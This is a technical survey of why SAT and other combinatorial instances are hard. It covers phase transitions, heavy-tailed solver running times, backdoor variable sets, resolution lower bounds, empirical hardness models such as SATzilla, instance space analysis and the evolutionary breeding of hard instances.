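A large backbone slows a backtracking solver. Each time the solver guesses a frozen variable wrongly, it may have to search an entire region that contains no solution before it can correct the guess. In random 3-SAT the backbone jumps in size at the threshold, whereas in random 2-SAT it grows smoothly.

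Gomes and Walsh describe experiments that mixed two-literal and three-literal clauses. Any fixed share of three-literal clauses makes the problem NP-complete, yet the search cost appeared to stay polynomial until that share reached about 40 per cent. Below 40 per cent, the two-literal clauses alone determine whether the formula is satisfiable. Above it, the backbone jumps and the formulas become hard. The jump may help explain the hardness, but it can't be the whole explanation, because some NP-complete problems have a smooth transition.

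The physicists' cavity method predicts that, below the threshold, the solutions separate into *clusters*. A series of small changes leads from one solution to another within a cluster, but a program has to change a large share of the variables at once to reach a different cluster. *Threshold existence for random NAE-k-SAT and random hypergraph 2-colourability* (2026) mentions that the method also predicts *condensation*, in which a few clusters come to contain most of the solutions.

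Clustering might explain why fast algorithms stop working long before solutions disappear. *The Algorithmic Phase Transition of Random k-SAT for Low Degree Polynomials* (2021) distinguishes the satisfiability threshold from an algorithmic threshold, the number of clauses per variable up to which a polynomial-time method finds solutions. A simple algorithm works below 2ᵏ/k clauses per variable. For k = 10 that is about 102, while the predicted satisfiability threshold is about 709. Later algorithms gain a factor of roughly log k, but the gap remains and widens as k grows.

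The *overlap gap property* turns this picture into a proof about a class of algorithms. The overlap of two assignments is the share of variables on which they agree. A formula has an overlap gap if two of its solutions can agree on many variables or on few, but never on a share within some intermediate range. The proof uses a stronger version that also covers solutions of two related formulas, and runs as follows:

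1. Take an algorithm whose output changes only slightly when one clause of its input changes.
2. Start with one random formula and replace its clauses one at a time until it has become an unrelated formula, running the algorithm after each replacement.
3. Compare every output with the first one. The overlap starts at 1 and ends low, because the last formula has nothing to do with the first.
4. Since each step changes the output only slightly, the overlap must at some point fall inside the forbidden range. The algorithm's outputs therefore cannot all have been solutions.

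*Sharp Thresholds for the Overlap Gap Property* (Kızıldağ, 2025) studies a version of the overlap gap property that involves more than two solutions at once. This version rules out a broad class of stable algorithms, and Kızıldağ found the exact ratio at which one form of it appears.

The argument fails without the restriction to stable algorithms. Suppose that each clause requires an odd number of its literals to be true, instead of at least one. Random formulas of this kind also have clustered solutions, but they are systems of linear equations, which Gaussian elimination solves quickly. The argument doesn't apply to elimination because changing a single equation can change values throughout its solution. The results of Mu and Hoos are another reason for caution, since local search worked well at the 3-SAT threshold at the sizes they tested. Most practical experience is with short clauses,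 where the theory is weaker than it is for long ones.

### What the ratio leaves out

Two formulas with the same size and ratio of clauses to variables can take very different amounts of work to solve. *The Satisfiability Constraint Gap* (Gent and Walsh, 1994) reports the number of search branches a version of DPLL needed on formulas with 100 variables and clauses of mixed lengths, with 100,000 formulas tested at each ratio. The median was highest at a ratio of 3.9, at 9 branches, but the worst formula at that ratio took 10,959, more than a thousand times as many.

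The hardest formula took 185,902 branches, at a ratio of 2.9, where most of these formulas are satisfiable and the median difficulty is low. Such formulas often contain a small set of clauses that is unsatisfiable on its own, or reduce to one after a bad early guess. The solver then has to find that set among many irrelevant clauses, and unit propagation and similar rules help little. At a ratio of 2.5, these rules set about 10 variables for every guess, compared with more than 70 at a ratio of 1.3. Gomes and Walsh say that better choices of variable, more propagation and smarter backtracking can greatly reduce the problem. They advise experimenters to look for outliers, because a curve of medians hides them.

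Where the easy region ends also depends on the solver. In one comparison on random 3-SAT, the median time of three complete solvers changed from polynomial to exponential growth at different ratios of clauses to variables. For GRASP, which adds new clauses when its search reaches a dead end, the change came near 3.8. For CPLEX, which treats the formula as an integer program, it came near 3. For CUDD, which builds a compressed diagram of all the solutions, it came between 0.1 and 0.5. Having many solutions helps a solver that needs to find only one, but it doesn't help CUDD.

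Generators can also produce instances that are misleadingly easy. According to Gomes and Walsh, several standard methods for generating random constraint problems are flawed at some settings. As the instances grow, almost all of them contain a variable with no usable value, so a simple check proves that there is no solution. A solver would look impressive on such instances regardless of how well it searches. Because the ratio leaves out so much, regression models of running time also use many other features of the instance.

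### Heavy tails and restarts

Running times can vary just as widely across repeated runs of one solver on the same instance, if the solver makes some of its choices at random. Researchers first noticed this in *quasigroup completion*, the problem of filling in a partly completed square so that each symbol appears once in every row and column. Most runs finished quickly, but a few took so long that the average kept rising as they added more runs. Running times like these have a *heavy-tailed* distribution, meaning that the probability of a run taking longer than t falls only as a power of t, much more slowly than in an exponential distribution.

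Suppose that every run takes at least a second and that the probability of needing more than t seconds is 1/√t. Half of all runs finish within 4 seconds, but the mean is infinite, and 16 per cent of runs are still going after 40 seconds. Restarting any run that hasn't finished after 4 seconds, with new random choices, reduces the expected total time to 6 seconds and the chance of needing more than 40 seconds to about 1 in 1,000.

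Restarts remove delays caused by unlucky early guesses, so a slow run is weak evidence that the instance itself is hard. They can't help if every run on a formula is slow. Modern solvers restart often but keep the clauses they have learned, so each attempt on an unsatisfiable formula builds on the previous ones.

### Backdoors and communities

If some of a solver's runs on a large formula are very short, the solver must have found a few decisions that settle everything else. In 2003, Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman called the variables in such decisions a backdoor. A *strong backdoor* is a set of variables such that, however they are set, a fast method such as unit propagation can solve what remains. Given a strong backdoor of b variables, a solver needs at most 2ᵇ runs of the fast method. A *weak backdoor* needs only one setting from which the fast method finds a solution, so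 only satisfiable formulas have weak backdoors.

Formulas that describe circuits have backdoors by construction. For example, a formula can describe a circuit with 20 inputs and 10,000 logic gates using one variable for each input and each gate. Once the inputs have values, unit propagation computes the output of every gate. The 20 inputs are therefore a strong backdoor, and a solver can settle the formula with about a million fast runs, one for each setting of the inputs, even though the formula has 2¹⁰⁰²⁰ assignments. Similarly, if a neural network's units switch between two linear pieces, a verifier can fix the piece for every undecided unit and quickly solve the remaining problem with linear programming.

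A backdoor is a set of variables that, once set correctly, makes the rest of a formula easy to solve. Williams, Gomes and Selman reported backdoors of only a few dozen variables in some structured formulas with thousands. But a backdoor can be a tiny share of the variables and still have too many settings to search. A formula for splitting a 2,048-bit number into two 1,024-bit factors needs several million variables. The bits of the two factors are well under 1 per cent of these and form a strong backdoor, meaning that the rest is easy however they are set, but they have 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible settings. The smallest backdoor is also hard to find in the worst case, so researchers use the idea more often to explain why a solver succeeded than to predict that it will.

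*Community structure* is easier to measure. A formula can be drawn as a graph with a point for each variable and a link between any two variables that share a clause. It has strong community structure if the points divide into groups with many links inside them and few between them. The usual measure is *modularity*, which is the share of all links that lie inside a group minus the square of that group's share of all link ends, summed over the groups. In 2012 Ansótegui, Giráldez-Cru and Levy found much higher modularity in industrial formulas than in random ones, as one would expect from products that engineers design in modules.

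A formula with high modularity can still be hard, however. Combining 100 copies of one hard unsatisfiable formula, each on its own set of variables, gives a formula with a modularity of 0.99 when each copy is treated as a community. To prove that the combined formula is unsatisfiable, a solver still has to refute one of the copies, which is as hard as refuting the original formula. An explanation based on communities therefore also has to account for the structure inside them.

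### Formulas that are hard at any ratio

Some short formulas defeat standard solvers even though people can see the answer at once. A *pigeonhole formula* encodes the claim that each of 11 pigeons sits in one of 10 holes and that no two share a hole. It has 110 variables, one for each pigeon and hole, and 561 clauses. Its ratio of clauses to variables, about 5.1, has nothing to do with its difficulty. Adding 10,000 new variables, each in a clause of its own, would lower the ratio to 1.04 but leave the contradiction just as hard to find.

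The difficulty comes from the kind of reasoning that solvers use. DPLL and its clause-learning successors in effect construct proofs by *resolution*, a rule that takes a clause containing x and another containing *not x*, and combines their remaining parts into a new clause. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs of the pigeonhole formulas grow exponentially with the number of holes. A solver limited to resolution can't avoid this growth through its choice of variables or restart policy. A solver that can add up inequalities finishes quickly, because the pigeons need at least 11 places and the holes provide at most 10.

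*Tseitin formulas* are contradictory sets of constraints on the edges of a graph. Each edge is a variable that can be true or false, and the constraint at each vertex is that the number of true edges meeting there must be odd, or that it must be even. For example, if exactly one of the two edges at each vertex of a triangle must be true, the counts at the three vertices add up to 3. But each true edge is counted twice, once at each end, so the total must be even, and there is no solution. On larger, well-connected graphs, resolution proofs of such contradictions are exponentially long, but Gaussian elimination, a method for solving linear equations, finds the contradiction quickly.

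If three edges meet at every vertex, a Tseitin formula has four clauses and 1.5 variables per vertex, or about 2.67 clauses per variable. Random 3-SAT formulas at that ratio are almost always satisfiable, and solvers usually find a solution with little effort. Someone who judged the Tseitin formula by its ratio would wrongly expect it to be satisfiable and easy to solve.

The region above the threshold is also less easy than the falling curve suggests. Chvátal and Szemerédi proved in 1988 that, at any fixed ratio above the threshold, almost all random formulas require exponentially long resolution proofs. A higher ratio only slows the growth. (Whether language models struggle with the same families as SAT solvers is a separate question, since a model need not reason by resolution.)

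### Why do solvers succeed on industrial formulas?

When a clause-learning solver quickly and correctly reports that an industrial formula is unsatisfiable, the formula must have a short resolution proof, because the solver has in effect found one. These formulas therefore lack whatever makes pigeonhole and Tseitin formulas hard. Small backdoors would explain why, since a strong backdoor with b variables guarantees a proof about 2ᵇ times as long as a single fast run.

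A solver may fail to find a short proof even when one exists. Atserias and Müller proved in 2019 that, unless P = NP, no fast method can always find a resolution proof close in length to the shortest one. Researchers don't yet know why solvers' rules of thumb so often find short proofs for formulas from engineering. They have shown that backdoors and communities are common in these formulas, but they have not found a quantity based on either that is quick to compute and guarantees a short run.

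Selection probably explains some of the success. Developers tune solvers on collections of industrial formulas, and engineers rewrite a problem when the first version takes too long, so the collections are skewed toward formulas that existing solvers can handle. A new source of instances, such as the verification of a new kind of neural network, has not been through this process, and solvers may do much worse on it even if its formulas look similar by every measure described here.

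## Can a solver's running time be predicted from the instance?

The ratio of clauses to variables poorly predicts how long a solver will take on a particular formula. Models that combine dozens of measurements predict running time much better, often to within a factor of three if new instances come from the same source as the training instances.

Researchers have used regression to predict running times since the mid-1990s. In 2002 Leyton-Brown, Nudelman and Shoham applied it to combinatorial auctions, in which people bid on bundles of items and the seller faces the NP-hard problem of finding the most valuable set of bids that don't overlap. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* reports that they could forecast the times of several solvers accurately on many kinds of auction, and that five to ten measurements of an instance often predicted the times as well as the full set.

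### Building a model

An empirical hardness model takes five steps to build:

1. Collect instances from the source of interest, such as random formulas of one size or the formulas that a chip designer produces.
2. Run the solver on each instance and record the time, stopping any run that reaches a limit.
3. Compute the features of each instance.
4. Fit a function that takes the features and returns the logarithm of the running time.
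5. Test the function on instances left out of the fit.

*Algorithm Runtime Prediction* lists 138 features for SAT. The simplest are the numbers of variables and clauses. Others, such as the average number of neighbours, come from graphs that link variables and clauses. Some measure how evenly variables occur in negated and unnegated form. Others count the clauses with at most one unnegated literal; a formula made only of such clauses is easy to solve.

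The most distinctive features come from *probing*, which means running a solver for a couple of seconds and recording what happens. A probe might count the clauses a clause-learning solver adds, or measure how close a local search gets to a solution. Probing with one type of solver often helps predict the running time of another.

### The regression

Let rᵢ be the solver's time on instance i in seconds, let yᵢ = log₁₀ rᵢ, and let xᵢ be the list of features. The simplest model predicts y as a weighted sum of the features,

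ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ.

*Ridge regression* chooses the weights w that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + ε Σⱼ wⱼ²,

where ε is a small constant such as 0.001. If X is the table with one row of features per instance, the solution is w = (XᵀX + εI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

The term with ε discourages large weights. If two features are almost equal, weights of 1,000 and −999 fit the data about as well as 1 and 0, but they would give absurd predictions for a new instance where the features differ.

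The model predicts the logarithm of the running time because running times vary so much. The running times of MiniSat, a popular SAT solver, spanned almost six orders of magnitude on formulas from SAT competitions. If the model predicted seconds, forecasting 10 seconds for a run that takes 1 would count the same as forecasting 3,009 for a run that takes 3,000. On a logarithmic scale, the first error is about 800 times larger. Taking logarithms also turns exponential growth into a straight line. When the time doubles every 21 variables, as it did in Mu and Hoos's experiments, each extra variable adds about 0.014 to y.

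Random formulas, however, are hardest at an intermediate ratio of clauses to variables, and a weighted sum of features cannot represent that peak. Researchers therefore add the squares and pairwise products of the features. Thirty features give 465 of these, and the program selects about 20 that predict well.

### The risk of a timeout

Fitting by least squares amounts to treating log time as normally distributed around the prediction, so the model can estimate the probability that a run exceeds a time limit. Suppose the predicted log₁₀ time in seconds has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the limit is 1,000 seconds. The log₁₀ of 1,000 is 3, which is two standard deviations above the mean, so the chance of a timeout is about 2.3 per cent.

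The mean of 2 gives a median time of 100 seconds. The average time is about 194 seconds, because long runs pull it up. If the standard deviation were 1 instead of 0.5, the median would still be 100 seconds, but the chance of a timeout would be about 16 per cent. A user who wants to avoid timeouts therefore needs to know the spread as well as the median.

The estimate is less trustworthy for longer time limits. For a limit of 10,000 seconds, the normal curve gives a probability of about 0.003 per cent that a run will exceed the limit. If the distribution were heavy-tailed beyond 1,000 seconds, with this probability falling as 1/√t, it would be 0.7 per cent, more than 200 times as high.

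### Runs that never finished

A run stopped after an hour shows only that the solver needs more than an hour. Statisticians call such data *right-censored*, as they do lifespan records for people who are still alive. Leaving these runs out removes the hardest instances, so the model underestimates running times. Recording them as one hour also leads to underestimates, though smaller ones.

A better method, by Schmee and Hahn, fits a model to the finished runs and uses it to estimate how long the stopped runs would have taken. In the example above, given that a run stopped at 1,000 seconds has a log time above 3, its expected log time is about 3.19, or about 1,540 seconds. The method records this value, refits the model and repeats. For random forests, which average many simple models, *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* instead draws a random value above the limit, because using the mean every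 time makes the model overconfident.

This helps only to a limited extent. When the researchers stopped all training runs of the optimisation program CPLEX after one second, the improved method gave unbiased forecasts only up to about two seconds. Recording the limit as the running time of each stopped run worked well for predictions below the limit. A model fitted with a one-hour limit can thus predict whether a run will finish within the hour, but it has little basis for predicting how long a run will take if it doesn't.

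### How accurate are the forecasts?

The largest comparison in *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* covers 11 solvers and 35 collections of instances from three problems: SAT, mixed integer programming (optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers) and the travelling salesperson problem. The error is the root mean squared error of log₁₀ running time on instances left out of the fit, so an error of 0.47 corresponds to a factor of about 3. The table gives some of the results for random forests.

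| Solver and instances | Error with only the cheapest features | Error with all features |
|---|---|---|
| MiniSat, software verification | 0.25 (factor of 1.8) | 0.08 (factor of 1.2) |
| Concorde, random travelling salesperson problems | 0.53 (factor of 3.4) | 0.45 (factor of 2.8) |
| MiniSat, mixed SAT competition formulas | 1.01 (factor of 10) | 0.47 (factor of 3) |
| Gurobi, mixed integer programs from many sources | 1.31 (factor of 20) | 1.17 (factor of 15) |

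For SAT, the quickest features to compute are the numbers of variables and clauses. On competition formulas, adding the other features reduces the typical error in predicted running time from a factor of 10 to a factor of 3. They take 109 seconds to compute on average, compared with an average solving time of 2,009 seconds, but on the worst formula they took longer than the one-hour limit for solving it. A set of features that took 21 seconds to compute had almost the same error.

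A random forest consists of *regression trees*. Each tree sorts instances into groups by comparing features with thresholds, then predicts the average log time of the training instances in the group. Forests were the best method overall, especially on mixed collections. Ridge regression was competitive on uniform collections, but on the mixed integer programs it made a few predictions for CPLEX so extreme that the error on the logarithmic scale was 270 million. A forest averages times from the training data, so it can't make such extreme predictions, but it also can't predict a time longer than the longest in that data.

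The models don't need much data. Training on a few hundred runs usually gave a correlation of at least 0.9 between predicted and actual times. Collecting 150 runs of up to five minutes each takes at most 12.5 hours on one machine.

### Separate models for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas

In 2004 Nudelman and others found that they could predict running times on random 3-SAT more accurately, and with simpler models, if they fitted satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas separately. The two models were very different. Luck matters more on satisfiable formulas, because the solver can stop at the first solution.

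Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown confirmed this for nine solvers and four kinds of formula in *Hierarchical Hardness Models for SAT* (2007). One kind encoded the quasigroup completion problem from the previous section. For the solver SatELite on these formulas, a single model was typically off by a factor of 2.7. Always choosing the better of the two specialised models would have reduced this to 1.8, but using the model for satisfiable formulas on every formula raised it to 31.

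A user doesn't know in advance which model applies, so Xu and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a formula is satisfiable. They then averaged the two models' forecasts, with weights that depended on this estimate. This was more accurate than using a single model. The forecasts also tended to be better when the classifier's probability was close to 0 or 1, which gives the user some indication of which forecasts to trust.

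### Predicting the answer itself

The classifier predicts the solver's answer instead of its running time, and its accuracy depends heavily on the mix of formulas. On random formulas with 3.26 to 5.26 clauses per variable, it was right 98 per cent of the time, but answering "satisfiable" below a ratio of 4.26 and "unsatisfiable" above it was right 96 per cent of the time. At the satisfiability threshold, where the ratio does not predict the answer, the classifier was right on 86 per cent of formulas with 400 variables. Some of its features came from probing runs, which can solve an easy formula.

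Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2012), in *Predicting Satisfiability at the Phase Transition*, removed this advantage by using 61 features whose computation cannot solve the formula. They generated 1,000 formulas at each of 21 sizes from 100 to 600 variables, with the ratio of clauses to variables set so that about half were satisfiable. A forest of 99 decision trees correctly predicted satisfiability for roughly 70 to 75 per cent of held-out formulas. Accuracy did not fall with size, even though the median solving time reached ten hours at 600 variables. A forest trained only on formulas with 100 variables was about as accurate at every size.

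Two features provided most of the predictive power. The first measures how unevenly the variables deviate from 0 and 1 in a relaxed version of the problem that lets them take fractional values. The second is the average imbalance between how often a variable appears with "not" and without it. A decision tree with three outcomes based on these features was right more than 65 per cent of the time at every instance size.

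These results show that the formulas contain cheap evidence about their own satisfiability. They don't make the forest a usable solver. At 500 variables, about a quarter of its "unsatisfiable" verdicts were wrong, and nothing in the verdict itself shows which. Running the forest again does not help, because it gives the same answer each time. (Some randomised algorithms are right at least two thirds of the time on *every* input, and repeating those does make errors rare. Here the 70 to 75 per cent is an average over formulas.)

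When nearly all the trees voted for the same answer, the forest was almost always right. But close votes were more common, and the trees tended to agree on formulas that were easier for an ordinary solver, where people had the least need for a forecast.

The accuracy also depends on half of the formulas being satisfiable. If only 1 in 100 were, and the forest kept its error rates for 500 variables, only about 3 per cent of its "satisfiable" predictions would be right. Such predictions are good enough for decisions about many formulas at once, such as which to try first or which running-time model to use, but they don't prove whether any single formula is satisfiable.

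### Choosing a solver for each instance

Solvers that do well on one kind of formula often do badly on another. *SATzilla2008*, by Xu, Hutter and colleagues, describes a system that exploits this by combining several solvers. SATzilla computes a formula's features, predicts each solver's running time and runs the solver with the shortest predicted time. It entered its first SAT competition in 2004 and won five medals in each of the 2007 and 2009 competitions.

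SATzilla won those medals with ridge regression, even though its forecasts were often wrong by a factor of ten. Choosing a solver only requires forecasts that are in the right order. If two solvers have predicted times of 10 and 1,000 seconds, each with an independent error of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, the order is wrong about 0.2 per cent of the time. The order is even more reliable when errors are correlated, as they often are, because an instance that is unexpectedly hard for one solver tends to be hard for others.

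Hellstern, Schacht and Zaefferer (2026), in *Comparing classical and quantum QUBO solvers*, studied the problem of setting variables to 0 or 1 to minimise a quadratic expression. One graph measurement ranked instances fairly well by the resources that one type of solver needed, but gave only a rough estimate of its running time. Neither this measurement nor the other features they tested yielded a useful rule for choosing a solver.

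### Forecasting the whole distribution

In *Neural Networks for Predicting Algorithm Runtime Distributions*, Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter (2017) predicted how a randomised solver's running time varies between runs on the same instance. They ran five solvers for SAT and planning 100 times on each of several thousand instances. In most of the seven data sets, a log-normal curve (a normal curve for the logarithm of the time) fitted the running times best.

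They then trained a small neural network to predict the curve's parameters from an instance's features. Earlier methods first fitted a curve to each training instance, then predicted each parameter separately. Their training instead fitted all the parameters together to make the observed times as probable as possible. The network predicted the distributions on new instances better than earlier methods did, even with only a few runs per training instance. However, the data included only instances that the solver always finished within the limit, so the results give little evidence about those most likely to time out.

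The best response to a 2.3 per cent risk of a timeout depends on where the variation in running time comes from. If the risk comes entirely from the solver's random choices, two independent runs in parallel reduce it to about 0.05 per cent. If it comes from properties of the instance that the features don't capture, then when one run times out, the other probably will too.

### Do learned features beat hand-made ones?

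Designing features takes expertise, and the programs that compute them can fail. *Algorithm Selection with Zero Domain Knowledge via Text Embeddings* (Szeider, 2026) mentions a 2024 finding that SATzilla's original feature program failed on more than a fifth of modern competition formulas. Recent work has tried to learn features instead of designing them.

*GraphBench* (2025) contains the best evidence on predicting running time. It includes more than 100,000 formulas and compares SATzilla's features with graph neural networks, which receive only the graph linking variables to clauses and pass information along its links. On formulas with at most 3,000 variables and 15,000 clauses, the best network reduced the prediction error for Kissat, a leading solver, from 0.64 to 0.51 on a base-10 log scale, or from a factor of 4.4 to a factor of 3.2. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had beaten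 SATzilla's features at this before.

For each of four solvers, the best network had a lower error than the hand-made features. The same network was best for Kissat and two others, but on the fourth solver its error was 0.86, compared with 0.69 for the hand-made features. Someone who had to choose a network in advance would therefore gain less than the best results suggest. The networks also ran out of memory on larger formulas, including many that people most want forecasts for.

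Language models have done well at choosing solvers. Szeider's method treats an instance as plain text. It shuffles the lines of the file, keeps the first 10,000 characters and passes them to a commercial model that turns text into a list of numbers. It finds the ten most similar training instances and picks the solver that did best on them. The method beat a random forest with hand-designed features on 9 of 11 collections from seven problem areas. On two of them, the forest was worse than always using the single best solver.

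The main exception was a large SAT collection, where the forest closed 75 per cent of the gap between using the single best solver throughout and always choosing the best solver for each formula. Szeider's method closed 68 per cent. Ten thousand characters are a tiny sample of a large formula, so the method may mostly recognise what kind of problem a file encodes. That could be enough to choose a solver, but it would not distinguish hard from easy instances of the same kind.

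Xia, Ansótegui and Szeider (2026), in *Synthesizing Feature Extractors*, had a language model write a program that computes 50 features for a given problem. They tested this on vehicle routing, car sequencing and the design of error-correcting codes, with five solvers to choose from. The new features identified the best solver up to 8.3 percentage points more often than an established set of 95 expert-made features. These figures come from the best of three attempts for each problem. People can read and correct the features, which they can't easily do with a neural network's internal numbers.

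Learned features can therefore beat hand-made ones, clearly for choosing solvers and so far only on small formulas for predicting time.

### Fast wrong answers

All of these models are trained on running times alone, so they cannot distinguish a fast wrong answer from a fast correct one. Suppose a fault makes a solver report "unsatisfiable" after 0.1 seconds on certain formulas that do have solutions. Unless someone notices, these runs enter the training data with a log time of −1, which marks the formulas as among the easiest. An accurate model will then predict that similar formulas are easy for this solver, and a selector choosing among several solvers will send them to it rather than to a correct solver that needs 100 seconds. More accurate running-time predictions would make this happen more often.

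The problem is greater for methods that run for a planned time and return the best solution found. Hellstern and colleagues observed that one of their solvers could get stuck in a suboptimal state and still return an answer. Their running-time model does not predict the probability of reaching the optimum, so it cannot be used to anticipate this failure.

The regression would work equally well with labels other than running time, if the right answers were known. Howe and others used it to predict a planner's probability of success as well as its time. *CIRCE Divines LLM Task Complexity from Constraint Structure* (2026) predicts whether a language model will answer a constraint problem correctly. The method converts the question into a graph of constraints, then either computes 41 SATzilla-style features or applies a graph neural network.

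## When do such predictions break down?

A model of running time is fitted to one collection of instances, and its predictions can be wrong for an instance from a different source. The new instance may have unfamiliar features, such as ten times as many variables as anything in the training data. It may also have familiar features but be slower to solve because of some property the model doesn't include. A user can notice unfamiliar features before running the solver, but can detect the effect of a missing property only from the running times.

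A modest shift can make a forecast of timeouts badly wrong. In the previous section's example, the predicted log₁₀ time had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so a run had a 2.3 per cent chance of exceeding the 1,000-second limit. Suppose the true mean for the new instances is 2.5, which raises the median time from 100 seconds to 316. The limit is then only one standard deviation above the mean, and the chance of a timeout is about 16 per cent. Individual forecasts are often wrong by that much even without a shift, but those errors go in both directions, whereas a shift adds an error in the same direction to every forecast.

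The user would soon notice a consistent error of 0.5, because random errors of that size average out to about 0.125 over 16 runs. They wouldn't notice a rise in the rate of wrong answers, because they don't find out which answers were wrong.

### Training on one family and testing on another

Researchers usually test a running-time model on held-out instances from the same collection as its training data, so these tests can't reveal the effect of a shift. The test on quasigroup formulas in the previous section is an exception. There, applying the model for satisfiable formulas to every formula raised the typical error from a factor of 2.7 to a factor of 31. Some of the test formulas were satisfiable, so the error on the unsatisfiable ones was presumably even larger.

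Yet a large change in the features does not always reduce accuracy. The forest trained to predict satisfiability on 100-variable formulas kept its accuracy on 600-variable formulas, which came from the same generator and were still satisfiable about half the time. The distance between two families' features therefore does not reliably predict how much accuracy a model will lose.

A solver's performance can also depend on where its instances come from. In *Distribution-Aware Programming*, Koganti, Mishra and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyse sample instances and write a solver specialised to them. One test used competition instances of the dominating set problem, which asks for the fewest points in a network such that every other point is next to a chosen one. The specialised solvers ran 75 to 125 times faster than the competition's own programs, but their solutions were somewhat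 worse. The accompanying theorem bounds the expected running time on new instances, assuming that they come from the same distribution and that every candidate program is correct. The bound is therefore not guaranteed to hold if a user's instances change.

### Mapping the tested instances

*Instance space analysis* shows which kinds of instance a test set covers. Kate Smith-Miles and co-workers developed it, and *instancespace* (2025), which describes a software package for the method, lists uses that range from sports timetabling to autonomous driving. Smith-Miles and Muñoz (2022), in *Instance Space Analysis for Algorithm Testing*, set out the steps:

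1. Run several solvers on many instances, compute the features of each instance, and label each result "good" or not by a chosen standard.
2. Keep a few features that correlate with performance and are not near-duplicates of each other.
3. Convert each instance's list of features f into two coordinates, z = Af, so that the instance becomes a point in a plane.
4. Outline each solver's *footprint*, the area where its good results cluster.
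5. Draw a boundary around the points that instances could plausibly occupy, given the range of each feature and the correlations between features. Empty areas inside it are kinds of instance that nobody has tested.

The table of numbers A has two rows and one column for each feature. The software chooses it so that features and performance rise or fall as steadily as possible across the plane. If F holds the features of all the instances, Y holds the solvers' performance and Z = AF holds the coordinates, the software minimises

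‖F − BZ‖² + ‖Y − CZ‖²,

where B and C are linear rules for recovering the features and the performance from the coordinates.

Smith-Miles and Muñoz demonstrate the method on 8,199 university timetabling problems and two solvers, SACP and TSCS. A random generator produced 4,492 of the problems, and a generator tuned to be more realistic produced 3,686. Only 21 were real, all from the University of Udine. SACP found the better timetable for 26 per cent of the problems, TSCS for 29 per cent, and they tied on the rest. The map showed that SACP did best when rooms had many spare seats, and TSCS when they had a moderate number. A selector that used only the map coordinates picked a best solver for 88 per cent of the problems, compared with 74 per cent for always using TSCS.

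The map also showed a weakness in the test set. The random problems had very different features from the real ones, and the results around many of the real ones were too mixed for the selector to recommend either solver confidently. *Features for the 0-1 knapsack problem based on inclusionwise maximal solutions* (2022) reports a similar gap for the problem of packing the most valuable items under a weight limit. Two data sets lay almost entirely in separate parts of the plane, although the method did not require this. A model fitted to one would have had little basis for predictions about the other.

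### What a flat map leaves out

Very different instances can share a point on the map. The timetabling map compresses seven features into two coordinates, so the features can change in five independent ways without moving the point. Two of the features are a score from a simple scheduling heuristic and the average number of conflicts between events that involve teachers. Raising either by one unit on the method's standardised scale moves the point by about one unit, but raising both by one unit moves it by only 0.09 because the two effects almost cancel.

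The method also makes unusual instances look more ordinary. Before projecting, the software caps feature values at five interquartile ranges (each the width of the middle half of the values) above or below the median. It is also likely to discard a property that hardly varies in the test set, because such a property can't show much correlation with performance there, even if it will make future instances hard. According to *Algorithm Instance Footprint* (2023), all the solvers share one map, built from the features that best predict performance on average. The map may therefore not show a weakness peculiar to one solver.

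A solver can also fall short inside its footprint. *Instance Space Analysis of Search-Based Software Testing* (2023) defines a footprint's *purity* as the share of instances inside it on which the solver's performance was good. SACP's footprint had a purity of 81.5 per cent, so SACP fell short on almost one in five of those instances. Some of these shortfalls may have been slight, since "good" meant at least as good as TSCS. The footprint covered 77 per cent of the mapped area, but area measures the variety of instances, so a particular user's instances could all lie in the remaining 23 per cent.

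Silent failures appear on the map only if the researcher knows the right answers. If the researcher rates a solver as good when it is fast, a fault that makes it return wrong answers quickly will enlarge its footprint, the region of the map where it is rated good.

Some theorists doubt that any list of features would be enough to describe the hard instances of a hard problem. *Report on Generic Case Complexity* (2007) states a "strong belief" that parameters cannot do so satisfactorily. This is a conjecture, but the history of the clause-to-variable ratio fits it well.

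### Breeding hard instances

Researchers can search for hard instances instead of waiting for them to turn up. *Hard Instances on Demand* (Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei, 2026) represents each instance as a list of numbers. For SAT, 3,000 whole numbers specify the three literals in each of 1,000 clauses over 200 variables. An optimiser generates a list, a program times the solver on the resulting formula, and the optimiser uses that time to choose the next lists. The optimiser needs no information about how the solver works. After a trial round to find the most effective optimisers, each full run tried 100,000 formulas.

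For SAT, each formula's score was the shortest time that any of three solvers took, so a formula counted as hard only if it slowed all three. The hardest bred formula took 12.0 seconds. Random sampling with the same number of attempts found no formula that took longer than 0.47 seconds, and a typical random formula of that size took about 0.01 seconds. A second bred formula, which took 11.1 seconds, was harder than 78 per cent of the 498 competition formulas in its size class. The only competition formulas that were as hard came from seven specially constructed families.

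By simple measures, the bred formulas look random. Every variable occurs, no clause appears twice, and the number of occurrences varies between variables about as much as in a random formula. But the hardest one took 13 times as long to solve as a random formula at the satisfiability threshold, and about 1,000 times as long as a typical random formula with the same numbers of variables and clauses. A model that used only those two numbers would underestimate its log₁₀ solving time by about three. Even a thirteenfold slowdown would raise the 2.3 per cent risk of a timeout to about 59 per cent. A model with probing features might predict better.

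Much of the hardness was specific to the solvers being targeted. A fourth solver, march, finished the 12-second formula in 0.63 seconds. In scheduling, the solver CP-SAT took 18.2 seconds on a small problem evolved to be hard for it, while another solver, CP Optimizer, took only 0.33 seconds. But hardness sometimes transferred. CP Optimizer took 239 seconds on a larger problem evolved to be hard for it, and CP-SAT could not prove a solution optimal within 600 seconds.

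Some of the apparent hardness was also luck. Concorde, a solver for the travelling salesperson problem, makes random choices that depend on a number called a *seed*. One instance with 20 cities took 9.97 seconds on the seven seeds used in the search, but only 1.31 seconds on 23 new seeds. The optimiser had selected this instance partly because those seven seeds happened to be slow on it. The solving time for another 20-city instance fell only from 13.5 to 8.0 seconds, and the time for the larger scheduling problem fell from 239 to 235 seconds.

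Fravel and colleagues describe such results as an empirical lower bound on how badly a named solver can behave, for a given encoding and search budget. They do not claim that the results show anything about worst-case complexity or solvers outside the search, or that they know why the instances are slow to solve. The instances are small, and the search may become impractical for larger ones, because each evaluation takes longer as the search finds slower instances. They estimate that their recommended procedure takes a few hundred to a few thousand processor-hours per problem at the sizes they studied.

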